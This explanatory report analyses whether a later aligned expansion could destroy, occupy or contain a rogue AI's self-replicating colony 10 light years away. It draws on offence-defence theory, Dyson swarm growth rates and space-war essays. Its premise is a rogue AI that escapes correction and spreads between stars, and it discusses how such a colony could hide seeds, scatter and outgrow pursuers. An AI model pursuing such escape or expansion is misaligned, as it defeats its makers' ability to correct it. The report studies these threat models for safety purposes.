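# Whether a later aligned expansion could remove a rogue AI's colony from another star

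## What is the question, and what would count as removing the colony?

A rogue AI is an artificial intelligence that acts on goals its makers did not intend and that no one can correct. Most writing about such systems concerns what they might do on Earth. Much less has been written about whether one could send machines to another star, build an industry there out of local rock and starlight, and go on to further stars. An aligned expansion is the settlement of space by people or by AI systems that act as people intend. The question is whether an aligned expansion that reached the same star decades or centuries after the rogue AI could remove its colony, meaning its machines and industry around that one star.

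That depends on how late they are, and also on what "remove" means.

### Two cases

The example here is a Sun-like star 10 light years from home. The rogue AI's probe leaves in year 0 at half the speed of light (0.5c) and arrives in year 20. The pursuers also travel at 0.5c. In the standard case they leave in year 30 and arrive in year 50. In the late case they leave in year 300 and arrive in year 320. The head start is the time between the colony's arrival and the pursuers' arrival, which is 30 years in the standard case and 300 years in the late case.

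| Event | Standard case | Late case |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue probe leaves home | year 0 | year 0 |
| Rogue probe arrives and starts to build | year 20 | year 20 |
| Light from its arrival reaches home | year 30 | year 30 |
| Pursuers leave | year 30 | year 300 |
| Light from their departure reaches the colony | year 40 | year 310 |
| Pursuers arrive | year 50 | year 320 |
| Earliest news of the result at home | year 60 | year 330 |

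These dates follow from the assumed distance and speed. They are measured on a clock at home and ignore the time a ship needs to speed up and brake. In the standard case, the pursuers leave just as light from the rogue probe's arrival gets home, so at launch nobody there has seen the colony build anything. In the late case, they have 270 years of its growth to study, but what they see is still ten years out of date. This delay, which the speed of light imposes on seeing, commanding and firing, is called light lag. The colony gets up to ten years' warning of the fleet if the launch is bright enough to notice.

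Half the speed of light is not an outlandish assumption. Armstrong and Sandberg argued in *Eternity in six hours* (2013) that a star-spanning civilization could relatively easily launch a project to settle the entire reachable universe. *What are the claims/arguments made in Eternity in six hours*, a LessWrong summary of the paper, lists probe speeds of 50 and 80 percent of light speed and reports that sending two probes would be enough for one to survive collisions on the way. The two-probe figure is for trips between galaxies. The summary also notes that there is much more matter between stars, but a trip of 10 light years is far shorter.

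Pre-emption means settling a star before a rival reaches it. The pursuers are too late to do that at this star, but they may still be able to do it at the neighbouring ones.

### From one seed to a whole star

The rogue AI could build an industry at a star 10 light years away by sending a self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that uses the material it finds on arrival to make more machines, including copies of itself. The idea goes back to John von Neumann's theory of self-replicating machines. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) describes such probes as still hypothetical and cites earlier designs of hundreds to thousands of tons. For a war, the relevant unit is the seed, the smallest package of machines that can rebuild a full industry from local material. Nobody knows how small a seed could be, but the LessWrong summary has a replicator of 500 tons, which can serve as a working figure.

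*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) pointed out that nobody had yet built a self-replicating factory, and said that building one might take the work of trillions of experts. This is a reason to doubt that the scenario is close, but it does little to settle who would win, because the pursuers need seeds too.

A working seed grows by compounding, and its doubling time is how long its self-replicating industry takes to double its mass. That industry would naturally build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors around a star that captures most of its light. The physicist Freeman Dyson had in mind a loose collection of objects on independent orbits, and he called the solid shell that many people picture mechanically impossible (Wright 2020, *Dyson Spheres*). An attacker would therefore face a great many targets instead of one. A swarm is also useful before it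 is complete, because the builder can use part of the power from the first collectors to make more of them (*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, 2021). Collectors may have military uses too. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) mentions speculation about Dyson spheres as directed-energy weapons.

A colony reaches saturation when it uses nearly all of its star's output and can grow only by leaving, but it could leave much earlier. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that a planetary system holds far more material than a probe needs to copy itself, so probes would tend to move on rather than fill each system. Pursuers who want to stop the spread therefore can't assume they have until saturation to do it.

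The usual yardstick for colonies of this size is the Kardashev scale, which sorts civilizations by the power they command. As *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) sets it out, Type I is close to the level of Earth when the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev was writing, Type II commands the energy of its own star, and Type III has energy on the scale of its galaxy. A later version makes the scale continuous:

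$$K = \frac{\log_{10} P - 6}{10}$$

where $P$ is power in watts, so that Types I, II and III fall at $10^{16}$, $10^{26}$ and $10^{36}$ watts. The Sun puts out about $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ watts. A colony that used all the light of such a star would score 2.06, and one that captured a hundredth of it would score 1.86. Those look like neighbours on the scale, but a hundredfold difference in power could easily decide a war.

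### A price is not a result

The claim that war in space is "defence-dominant" uses a term from international relations. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the classic definition. The offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own, and the defence has the advantage when it is easier to protect and hold than to advance, destroy and take. Jervis split this idea into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with a given set of forces, it is better to strike or to wait.

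Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann's 1998 article *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* expresses the spending question as a ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the defender's forces. The ratio excludes a state's wealth and military skill, which are treated as separate factors that also affect whether an attack works.

The offence-defence balance, applied to a star system, compares the resources an attacker must use to take or destroy something with those the defender must use to keep it. A situation is defence-dominant when keeping something requires far fewer resources than taking it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how early events could fix the long-term future, uses "defence-dominant" in nearly the same sense.

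None of this says who wins. Call the ratio $r$, the attacker's budget for the fight $A$ and the defender's budget $D$. Roughly, the attack succeeds when

$$A > rD$$

There is little evidence for any particular value of $r$. The forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* gives 5 as a guess for a conflict between two star systems with Dyson swarms, and describes 20 as plausible. Both figures are presented as opinion, but they are good enough for an illustration. Suppose the pursuers can draw on one full Dyson swarm and the colony has a hundredth as much power. The pursuers need a little over 5 percent of their power at $r = 5$ and a little over 20 percent at $r = 20$, so they win either way, even though the ratio favours the defender. If the colony instead reaches saturation around an equal star and puts everything into defence, the pursuers need more than five stars' worth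 of power at the lower ratio and more than twenty at the higher one, so with a single star they lose.

Jervis's strongest conclusion is that aggression becomes next to impossible if the defence has enough of an advantage and the states are roughly equal in size. A 30-year-old colony and the civilization it came from may be very unequal in size.

The inequality is crude. The ratio has to include the resources needed to send forces across 10 light years, which could be most of the total, and it probably changes as the colony grows. *3 stages* similarly says that any claim about the balance between star systems has to state how developed the systems are.

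Defence-dominance could also help the rogue AI, even if the AI is the aggressor, because it benefits whoever holds the ground. In Jervis's example from the First World War, Germany took part of France early on, and the dominance of the defence then made it very hard for Britain and France to push it out. Jervis adds that this helps an aggressor only if defences go up quickly, and not if they take years of peacetime construction. The colony's head start would give it those years, so even defences that are slow to build could help it.

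### What the pursuers might be after

Jervis's definition combines destroying and taking, which matters little when two armies share a border. Around a distant star, one can happen without the other, and the pursuers might also settle for less than either or insist on more.

Destroying all the colony's industry means wrecking its collectors, factories and computers. The pursuers could do this without occupying the system, using beams or relativistic projectiles, which are objects sent at a large fraction of the speed of light to destroy by impact. Neither needs to brake. The rogue AI can make its machines harder to hit by giving them jitter, small random changes of course that make their future positions unpredictable. But collectors are little use far from their star, and the star's position is known, which narrows the area the pursuers have to target.

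If the pursuers want to use the system themselves, someone has to arrive, slow down, build and keep control. *3 stages* treats this as the test of a successful attack, because a beaten defender could have spacecraft waiting outside the system, ready to return and turn the debris into a new swarm. But occupation is the easier goal in one respect, because an occupier with most of the star's power could tolerate a few hidden remnants as long as it could beat them whenever they tried to grow.

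Eradicating every seed allows no such margin, and the main difficulty becomes finding the seeds rather than destroying them. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) estimates that a typical system has $10^{22}$ to $10^{23}$ kilograms of material for probes, if only the smaller planets are usable. If a colony had made the lower amount into machines and an attack destroyed all but a millionth of them, the remainder would weigh as much as 20 billion seeds of 500 tons each. Most wreckage is not a seed, and a young colony may have processed far less material, but one surviving seed is enough to start again. *MAD with Aliens* (2013), a paper on deterrence between civilizations, holds that no attack can be certain of complete success, because self-contained habitats in the outer reaches of a system might escape the first blows and colony ships might already have left.

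Containment means leaving the colony in place while preventing it from settling more stars, and the difficulty is ships that have already left. If a seed departs at 0.5c in year 45, it is 2.5 light years away when the pursuers arrive in year 50, and a ship with the same top speed can never catch it. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, reached a similar result for hypothetical probes that mutate and prey on their own kind. He argued that one probe cannot easily chase down another between the stars, and that predators starting on one side can never catch a front expanding on the other. He allowed that enough predators, spread around the point of origin, might contain the others. To do this, the pursuers would have to reach the surrounding stars first, where they would have the defender's advantage.

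Success at one of these goals can go with failure at another, as some hypothetical endings show:

| How it ends | Industry destroyed? | System taken? | Every seed at the star gone? | Spread stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombardment with no follow-up | yes | no | probably not | for a time |
| Expedition wins, but some seeds stay hidden | yes | yes | no | while the occupier keeps watch |
| Expedition clears the star, but one seed left in year 45 | yes | yes | yes | no |
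| Pursuers hold all the surrounding stars and leave the colony alone | no | no | no | yes, if nothing slips past |

### What both sides can build, and who has studied this

In either case, nothing travels faster than light and neither side can use unknown physics. *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (Beren Millidge, 2025) rules out the same things, along with wormholes and time travel, because any of them would make the outcome unpredictable. Both sides also know how to build anything that known physics allows. This assumption favors the colony, because pursuers who leave in year 300 bring no better science despite the extra centuries of research. But the colony still needs factories to build what it knows how to build, and in the standard case it has had only 30 years to make them.

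Two brief searches, one of the web and one of scientific preprints, found no detailed published study of this exact case. In *war in space*, a talk for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin calls the literature on wars in space "tiny". A draft essay, *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, covers a similar subject, but it focuses on the risk that friendly AI might never go to space because the companies, armies and governments that control it might not want to. *3 stages* discusses single star systems, mostly as prizes for rival human factions. Millidge's essay covers the weapons in the most detail, but it considers two evenly matched civilizations that each control a whole galaxy and fight across 2.5 million light years, 250,000 times the distance in the standard case.

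## Why is war in space thought to favour the defender, and does that cover a single young colony?

People who expect space to favour the defender mostly point to the same few physical facts. Beren Millidge, who says he is an AI researcher and not a physicist, explains them at the greatest length in an essay that uses a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda as its example. He concludes that an attacker would have to spend far more mass and energy than a well-prepared defender, and would be extremely unlikely to wipe it out.

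### The argument for whole galaxies

Millidge starts with two sides that match to within about a factor of ten in energy and number of stars. Both have all the technology that physics allows, and both expect conflict.

The rest of the argument is mostly about the difficulty of attacking across such distances. An attacker who fires projectiles must accelerate each one to a large fraction of the speed of light, and never gets the mass back. The defender can use a laser to push them slightly sideways instead of destroying them, because space is so empty that a projectile that misses its target will almost certainly miss everything else too. Invasion ships are at a greater disadvantage because they must also slow down. If they use rockets, they have to carry fuel for braking and point a bright exhaust at the defender. If they drag a magnetic sail through thin gas instead, the drag gives off radiation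 that also reveals them.

Beams avoid most of these drawbacks, but they must be aimed using old information. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so the information is 5 million years out of date by then. The attacker can still predict where stars will be, but not where to find a habitat that occasionally changes course. Projectiles can search for their targets as they approach, but they travel slower than light, so the defender may see them coming.

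These advantages help only a defender who has spread out. Millidge's ideal civilization draws the hydrogen out of its stars and lives in billions of habitats, which carry their own fusion fuel and shift their orbits at random every few thousand years. It treats anything still orbiting a star as expendable. Spreading out wastes some energy and slows thought, since signals take longer to pass between scattered computers.

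The defender must also have prepared. Millidge recommends sensors far outside the galaxy, lasers with overlapping fields of fire, spare factories left cold on obscure orbits, and forces that can destroy any self-replicating probe that gets through. Those forces are important because the attacker's best chance, in this account, is to land a few such probes amid the wreckage and let them multiply behind the defender's lines.

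### Where the advantage shrinks

Millidge argues that the defender's advantage is smaller between neighbouring star systems, which would include a colony 10 light years away. Offence and defence are "much more finely balanced" there, because attackers aim with fresher information and defenders get less warning. The defender keeps a small advantage, but only by using the same dispersed and mobile arrangement. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggests cost ratios of 5 and 20, which are hard to reconcile with this because neither would normally count as small.

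The defender's age matters as well as its distance. Millidge thinks destroying a young or inexperienced civilization in a first strike could take far fewer resources than destroying a mature one, and describes humanity as extremely vulnerable now and still vulnerable while it builds its first Dyson swarm.

The essay also predicts short wars early in a galaxy's history, wherever rival settlers arrive at roughly the same time. Elsewhere it warns that latecomers will find it hard to win back inhabited territory, but it doesn't say how late is too late. In a galaxy that light takes about 100,000 years to cross, head starts of 30 and 300 years could both count as arriving at roughly the same time. But if industry doubles every few years, the longer head start allows far more growth.

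Anders Sandberg, co-author of *Eternity in six hours*, also thinks the answer changes with scale. In *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, an interview with Rob Wiblin, he says that a missile fired at someone on Mars takes months to arrive, so the target has months to move. In Earth orbit everything is close and fast, which makes lasers, missiles and debris very dangerous. At the largest scales, the expansion of the universe pulls the two sides apart and defence wins easily. In between, he suggests that better interstellar travel might make each solar system "easily accessible", while a war across a whole galaxy might again take too long to set up. He calls the matter very unclear, but if his suggestion is right, a war between stars 10 light years apart is at one of the scales where attack could work.

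Wiblin presented Millidge's argument to a wider audience in 2026. He says the dynamics strongly favour the defender "so long as they prepare ahead of time", and that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. He keeps the exception for naive or early civilizations. He also says that the defender's edge grows with distance, but doesn't mention that it nearly disappears between neighbouring stars, which is the part that matters here. His confidence adds little independent evidence because he is retelling Millidge's argument.

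In the Forethought essay on path-dependence, the philosopher Will MacAskill writes that if star systems are strongly defence-dominant, the groups that first hold them could in principle hold them indefinitely. He considers it plausible that widespread settlement of space would create this situation, but notes that past periods of defence-dominance ended because attackers eventually found answers to castles and trenches. If star systems are that defensible, a rogue colony would be as permanent as any other. MacAskill's argument is conditional, so it does not prove that star systems are defence-dominant.

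### An 80 percent guess, and the soft-target objection

In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) asked whether good values might lose to "locusts", his name for agents that only want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Some of his acquaintances tell him not to worry because they think space warfare is defence-dominant. Carlsmith says he is no expert on the physics, but he sounded surprised at how sure they were.

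In one of the replies, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that the dynamics of space combat are "obviously unclear", but that defence-dominance "in most respects" is perhaps 80 percent likely. He concluded that leaving locusts entirely unchecked would lose about 20 percent of the future's expected value. The 80 percent is a personal judgement, and the thread includes no calculation to support it.

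Another reader asked for the reasoning. The reply, which also appears to be Greenblatt's from its place in the exchange, was that things in space are far away and take a lot of resources to reach quickly. On this view, whoever gets to some resources first can use a small fraction of them for defence, and an attacker would have to use far more to overcome it.

The same comment raises what it calls a major counterargument, that the most efficient large structures may be soft targets because they can't change course fast enough to avoid being hit. The defender would then have to give up those structures to be safe, and that loss counts against defence even if the lasers and sensors need few resources. A commenter on the draft essay *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* made a similar point from the attacker's side, suggesting that one projectile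 might collapse a huge structure using far fewer resources than it took to build. That applies more to a single connected structure than to a Dyson swarm, whose collectors orbit separately. But those collectors still have to face the star, and large thin sheets are hard to move out of a projectile's path.

Greenblatt clarifies the 80 percent figure in a follow-up in the same thread, where he explains that "defence-dominant" meant that the first to reach some resources can defend them with little effort from others who want those resources. This covers pursuers who want to occupy the colony's system, but not those who would settle for leaving it in ruins, since they don't need anything there left intact.

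Defence-dominance would also have a drawback for people with good values. Another commenter under Carlsmith's talk pointed out that if a distant offshoot of civilization created suffering on a vast scale, defence-dominance would prevent anyone from fighting a just war to end it. An aligned expansion facing a rogue AI's colony would be in much the same position.

### The case for attacking first

Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense*, published in the journal *Space and Defense*, argues the opposite, that war in space favours the attacker. The paper starts from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who considered defence the stronger form of war. On Earth, defenders can hide, fortify their positions and fight close to their supplies, while attackers tend to lose strength as they advance. Kleitz argues that most of these advantages disappear in space because it is transparent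 and everything in it is remote. Kleitz concludes that the side that seizes and keeps the initiative has the advantage, and that the best defence is an immediate, coordinated counterattack.

The setting is conflict between states, where a first-strike advantage creates instability and the remedies are deterrence and arms control. Others read the evidence differently, even for present-day space strategy. An article in The Space Review uses Clausewitz to argue in favour of defence, and Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance decisively towards the defender.

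Of Kleitz's two reasons, transparency applies better to a colony at another star than remoteness does. Remoteness hurts both sides in Earth orbit, because a satellite's owner has to resupply it from the ground just as the attacker does. At another star, only the pursuers are far from home, because the colony has its mines, factories and power all around it. Transparency still applies, because an industry that uses a noticeable share of a star's light has to give off waste heat, which distant telescopes could detect. But the pursuers' engines are visible too, and small cold machines may stay hidden even when the industry as a whole is obvious.

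### The same premises at 10 light years

Applying Millidge's war scenario to the colony changes most of the numbers. The entries for the two cases here, and the projectile warning times, come from simple arithmetic.

| | Two galaxies | Standard case | Late case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in light years | 2.5 million | 10 | 10 |
| Age of the aiming information when a beam hits | 5 million years | 20 years | 20 years |
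| Longest possible warning of a projectile at 0.9c | about 280,000 years | about 13 months | about 13 months |
| Time the defender has had to prepare | millions of years | 30 years | 300 years |
| Stars on the defending side | a whole galaxy | one | one or more |

Being close to the colony doesn't reduce the energy an attacker needs to launch a ship, because the ship coasts once it is moving. Getting it to half the speed of light takes the same energy whether it is going 10 light years or 2.5 million. For a 500-ton seed, that is about $7 \times 10^{21}$ joules before any losses or braking, which equals eleven hours of all the sunlight that falls on Earth, or roughly 20 microseconds of the Sun's total output. That is a lot of energy for a civilization that has stayed on one planet, but trivial for the owner of a Dyson swarm. The colony still has an advantage, because deflecting an incoming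 projectile should take less energy than launching it. How much less depends on the weapons and on how early the colony spots them.

The attacker's outdated information protects the defender much less over these shorter distances. A machine can't stray nearly as far in 20 years as in 5 million, and a beam of a given initial width spreads 250,000 times less on the way. Working out whether 20 years of random movement is still enough to save a collector would require real speeds and beam sizes.

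Growth gives a young colony some of that protection back. Suppose, for illustration, that the colony doubles every two years and is ten light-years away. A beam that arrives in year 50 must be fired in year 40, and the attackers must aim it using light that left the colony in year 30. The colony doubles ten times between years 30 and 50, so about 99.9 percent of the machines there when the beam arrives were built after that light left. The attackers could still fire at the region around the star where collectors are most useful, but they would be guessing at what was there. A colony that has filled its system and stopped growing is easier to map, but it also has far more to fight back with.

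The premise that the two sides are equal does not hold. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned critique of Millidge, calls the whole result circular because it assumes symmetry when asymmetry is normal. That goes too far, because defence can take fewer resources than attack whatever the size of the two sides, and the critique considers the conclusion about galaxies probably right. Who wins still depends on how many resources each side has.

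Either side could have more resources. If the home civilization never builds much beyond Earth, the colony needs to capture only one part in two billion of its star's light to match all the sunlight that reaches Earth. If the aligned expansion has instead settled many stars, they can combine their resources. Suppose attackers need 5 times the defender's resources to win. Just over 500 Sun-like systems, each giving 1 percent of its output, could then overcome a saturated colony that devotes all its output to defence. If attackers need 20 times as much, it would take just over 2,000 systems. Most stars near the Sun are much dimmer than the Sun, so an actual coalition would have to be larger still, and its members would be spread over far more than 10 light years.

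The rogue AI may also have been settling stars in the meantime. Aviel Parrack, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, worries that more competitive offshoots of a civilization would gather resources faster and become more powerful than everyone else. Parrack had earlier answered that the universe is probably defence-dominant, but this is less reassuring as the gap in resources grows.

The colony's youth hurts it most on the remaining premise, that the defender is dispersed and prepared. A mature galaxy that diverts a share of its output to defence loses only that share, but in a growing colony the loss compounds. If the colony that doubles every two years puts a third of its output into sensors, lasers and hidden stores that do nothing for growth, its doubling time rises to three years. After 30 years it has grown about 1,000-fold instead of 33,000-fold. In the late case this hardly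 matters, because at either pace the colony would run out of easily used material well before year 320.

The rogue AI could grow first and arm later. If it noticed the pursuers' launch, it would have ten years of warning in which it could scatter its machines and build weapons. Millidge warns against relying on this, because a beam arrives at the same moment as the first sign that it was fired. Growing first is therefore a reasonable risk against ships, but a poor one if the home civilization already has a powerful enough beam.

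Even in 300 years, the colony could not fully copy Millidge's ideal defence. Lifting a kilogram of hydrogen clear of a Sun-like star takes about $1.9 \times 10^{11}$ joules. If the colony devoted the star's entire energy output to this for 300 years, it would remove about three Earth masses, or one hundred-thousandth of the star. That might be ample fuel for scattered habitats, if their reactors can burn ordinary hydrogen. But the star would remain, and any collectors the colony kept around it would still be easy targets.

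## How strong would the colony be when the pursuers arrive?

The colony's strength depends first on how long it has had to build. If the pursuers leave $L$ years after the rogue probe, and the star is $d$ light years away, the head start is

$$H = L + \frac{d}{v_p} - \frac{d}{v_r}$$

where $v_p$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the pursuers and the rogue probe as fractions of the speed of light. When both travel at 0.5c the flight times cancel, so the head start equals the launch delay.

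The head start can also be negative. Suppose a rogue probe travels at 0.1c and arrives in year 100. Pursuers who leave in year 50 at 0.5c overtake it in year 62.5 and arrive in year 70. They then have 30 years to prepare for the probe, so they become the defenders. With the standard launch delay of 30 years, the pursuers arrive before any rogue probe slower than 0.2c. With a delay of 300 years, a probe needs only a little over 3 percent of light speed to arrive first.

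### Fifty-eight doublings

A self-replicating industry that starts with mass $M_0$ and has a doubling time $T$ grows as

$$M(t) = M_0 \times 2^{t/T}$$

until it runs out of starlight or usable matter. For a Sun-like star the light should run out first. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest collectors made of a film about 0.001 millimetres thick, held up by stiffer struts. Enough iron film to surround the Sun at Mercury's distance would weigh about $3 \times 10^{20}$ kilograms, or roughly a third of Ceres, the largest asteroid. A seed of one tonne has to double about 58 times to reach that mass.

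The one-tonne seed is a guess. Armstrong and Sandberg use a 30-gram replicator as their model and treat 500 tons as the upper limit. The Initiative for Interstellar Studies' *von Neumann AI Probe* project estimates that a payload with the computing power of one human brain would weigh dozens to hundreds of tons with 2050 to 2060 technology. The seed's mass matters less than the doubling time. To reach the same size as a colony grown from a one-tonne seed, a 500-ton seed needs nine fewer doublings and a 30-gram seed needs fifteen more, while the plausible doubling times differ by far larger factors.

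The table applies the growth law to the two cases, assuming that the colony has no setbacks and uses everything it builds to grow further.

| Doubling time | Time to a full swarm | After a 30-year head start | After a 300-year head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 29 years | full swarm, finished a year earlier | full swarm for 271 years |
| 1 year | 58 years | about 1 billion tonnes | full swarm for 242 years |
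| 5 years | 290 years | 64 tonnes | full swarm for 10 years |

In the late case, the pursuers meet a full swarm at all three rates. In the standard case, they could meet anything from a full swarm to two or three lorryloads of machinery. The billion tonnes in the middle row is about four billionths of a full swarm. If all of it were thin collectors close to the star, it would still catch about eight times as much light as Earth receives from the Sun. A real colony would catch less, because much of its mass would be factories and mining machines.

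Small changes also make a large difference in the standard case. With a six-month doubling time, the colony would have built less than half a percent of a swarm if the pursuers arrived five years sooner. If it spent a third of its output on defence from the start, as in the earlier example, it would have a few millionths of a swarm after 30 years.

### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known construction estimate comes from Armstrong and Sandberg, who worked out how quickly machines could turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm. They assumed that:

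- The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A third of the sunlight that the collectors catch arrives back at the planet as useful energy.
- A tenth of that energy lifts material into space, at about nine megajoules per kilogram.
- Half the planet's material is suitable for collectors.
- Turning the material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.

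On these assumptions, the machines take Mercury apart in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. The collectors weigh 3.92 kilograms per square metre, about 500 times heavier than the bare film. The last collectors would be in place about five years after the planet was gone, so the full swarm takes about 36 years.

The five years is the delay between lifting rock and getting it back as finished collectors, not the doubling time. Each square metre of collector supplies enough energy to lift the rock for another square metre in about three days, so the first collectors send up material for several hundred times their own area during that delay. As a result, collector area doubles about every eight months. In the standard case, a colony growing at this rate would be capturing roughly a five-hundredth of its star's light when the pursuers arrived.

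That colony would have to land with its square kilometre of panels ready. At 3.92 kilograms per square metre, the panels would weigh nearly 4,000 tonnes. A one-tonne seed would need another 12 doublings, or about eight years, to build them. The assumptions also set no separate limit on how fast the colony can build mines, refineries and launchers, so the result is better evidence for the power of feedback than for the 31-year figure.

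Recent estimates of construction time add little to this. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) says that a swarm of collectors made from Mercury could take decades to build, but it attributes that speed to the same feedback loop. It places the swarm at ten times the Sun's radius, where a complete sphere has about a seventieth of the area of one at Mercury's distance. The swarm would therefore need about six fewer doublings, but the collectors would have to survive sunlight about 450 times stronger than at Earth.

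### How fast could an industry double?

More recent work on doubling times is nearly all about Earth. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its output about once a year. The doubling time is still well under two years after accounting for construction delays, and running on solar power instead of fossil fuels brings it closer to two.

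Binder's technical series drops the restriction to existing methods. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* designs a solar industry for fast copying, with flimsy panels that need to last only a year. A panel weighs about 100 grams per square metre and is more like agricultural plastic sheeting than a normal solar module. The shortest doubling time is between ten days and a month, after allowing for factories, storage, power lines and transport delays. This estimate covers only energy. According to the post, robots and chips have longer supply chains and could limit growth more.

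Other estimates fall in between. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives months as a plausible doubling time for a robot population that pays for its own growth. It also notes that duckweed doubles its mass in under 48 hours and that fruit flies reproduce quickly. These organisms show that fast copying is physically possible, but unlike the robots, they don't have to smelt metal or make computer chips.

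At the slow end, Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* found that actual robot production doubles about every three years, averaged over all types. Robert Freitas's 1980 design for a self-replicating probe, the source of Armstrong and Sandberg's 500-ton limit, is slower still. It would take 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathers fuel slowly, so it would not finish its first copy within the 300-year head start.

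None of these numbers applies directly to a one-tonne seed on an asteroid. Binder's yearly doubling is for an economy that already has all 402 industries, while the seed has to build whatever it needs from almost nothing, so its early doublings could be much slower than its later ones. If it took ten years to set up its first complete set of factories and then doubled every six months, it would again have only a few millionths of a swarm after 30 years. On the other hand, a collector at Mercury's distance gets about 45 times the average sunlight of a good site on Earth and doesn't need to store energy for the night.

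Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says that almost nobody has worked out how hard it would be for AI to build Dyson swarms, interstellar probes and similar projects. It cites Armstrong and Sandberg's paper as an example of the closest existing work, and Binder's solar design as the only public analysis that adds explicit assumptions about AI. The evidence is therefore thin, but completing a full swarm in 30 years would require doubling about every six months, which is only twice as fast as Binder's figure for 2017 methods. If both sides can build anything that known physics allows, pursuers in the standard case would be unwise to count on finding an unfinished colony.

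### What could hold it back

The colony could not simply copy today's solar plants, because they use too much copper. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the amount at about 5.5 tons per megawatt. At that rate, turning a third of a Sun-like star's output into electricity would take twice Mercury's mass in copper. Binder's thin panels also use scarce elements, and building about 100 terawatts of them would exhaust Earth's known reserves of caesium and iodine. A full swarm would have to be made almost entirely of common materials such as iron, silicon and aluminium, as Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors and heat engines probably could be.

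The colony would still need small amounts of rarer elements for electronics, and somewhere to make chips. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* had expected advanced chip production to be the main bottleneck on doubling physical capital, but concluded that it probably wouldn't prevent fast growth. The colony might also be able to use older, simpler chips if its designs allowed for them.

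Waste heat is a serious problem for the Mercury plan. Nine-tenths of the energy that reaches the planet isn't used to lift material, and most of it would end up as heat. If the machines removed most of the planet within four years, a surface the size of Mercury's would have to reach about 13,000 kelvin to radiate that heat away, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. The machines would need enormous radiators or a much slower schedule.

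The thin swarm mostly avoids this, because it needs far less material and can take it from many small bodies at once. *Part 4* uses 13 megajoules per kilogram for steel. If the film takes the same energy per kilogram, radiators at 1,000 kelvin would need less than a ten-millionth of the swarm's area to shed the heat from making the last half of the film in six months.

Failed copies could determine the outcome in the standard case, even though they slow growth less than one might expect. Suppose every machine tries to copy itself every six months and half the copies don't work. The colony then grows by half every six months instead of doubling, and takes about 50 years to become a full swarm instead of 29. After 30 years, it is about eight million times smaller than it would have been without failures. If machines also wear out as fast as working copies appear, the colony stops growing.

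Collisions become a problem as the swarm fills up. *Ground to Dust* (2025) calculates that a full swarm with randomised orbits and no guidance would destroy itself within about a year. Armstrong and Sandberg don't consider coordination a major difficulty, since orderly orbits are possible and collectors have plenty of energy for small corrections. They may be right about a working swarm, but the colony would have to keep controlling the collectors' orbits for as long as it wanted their energy.

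A resource-poor planetary system would be a setback, but the rogue AI can choose its target. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* argues that self-replicating probes would look for systems with enough heavy elements. The film for a full swarm would also take only about 3 percent of the usable material in a typical system, by the lower estimate given earlier. The system is therefore more likely to lack a convenient place to start than enough matter to finish. A seed that has to travel between several bodies to collect its ingredients could lose years at the beginning, before it has copied itself.

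### After the light runs out

After saturation, another century adds little to the colony's power, but the colony can still use that time to scatter hidden stores and build sensors, which could make it harder to remove.

Growth across many stars is slower. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, treat a civilization's power as proportional to the volume of space it has settled. To keep growing at a constant rate $r$, a settled sphere of radius $X$ must expand at speed $rX/3$, which would eventually exceed the speed of light. If the sphere can expand at no more than 0.5c, growth of 15 percent a year must slow once the radius reaches 10 light years. From then on, power can grow no faster than the cube of time.

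Cubic growth could still change the late case. Suppose the home civilization starts settling other stars at 0.5c in year 30, and each new settlement needs 58 years to build a full swarm. Settlements up to about 58 light years from home could then finish their swarms and send ships that reach the colony by about year 320. A sphere of that radius holds roughly 3,000 stars. Most are far dimmer than the Sun, though a few, such as Sirius and Vega, are far brighter. This is roughly the scale of the coalition implied by the earlier cost ratios, which was 500 to 2,000 Sun-like systems if each gave a hundredth of its output.

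In the late case, a home civilization that spends the 300 years expanding would still have a chance. But the rogue AI could also expand from its own star, and it could launch its first ships long before it finished its swarm.

### Leaving early, waiting, or staying at home

Anyone planning an interstellar voyage has to consider that a later ship might be faster. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) calls the extreme version of this the incessant obsolescence postulate, which holds that whenever a probe leaves, a later one will arrive sooner with better equipment. The paper presents this as a postulate rather than a law, and notes that an optimum launch date exists because of how technical progress and relativity combine.

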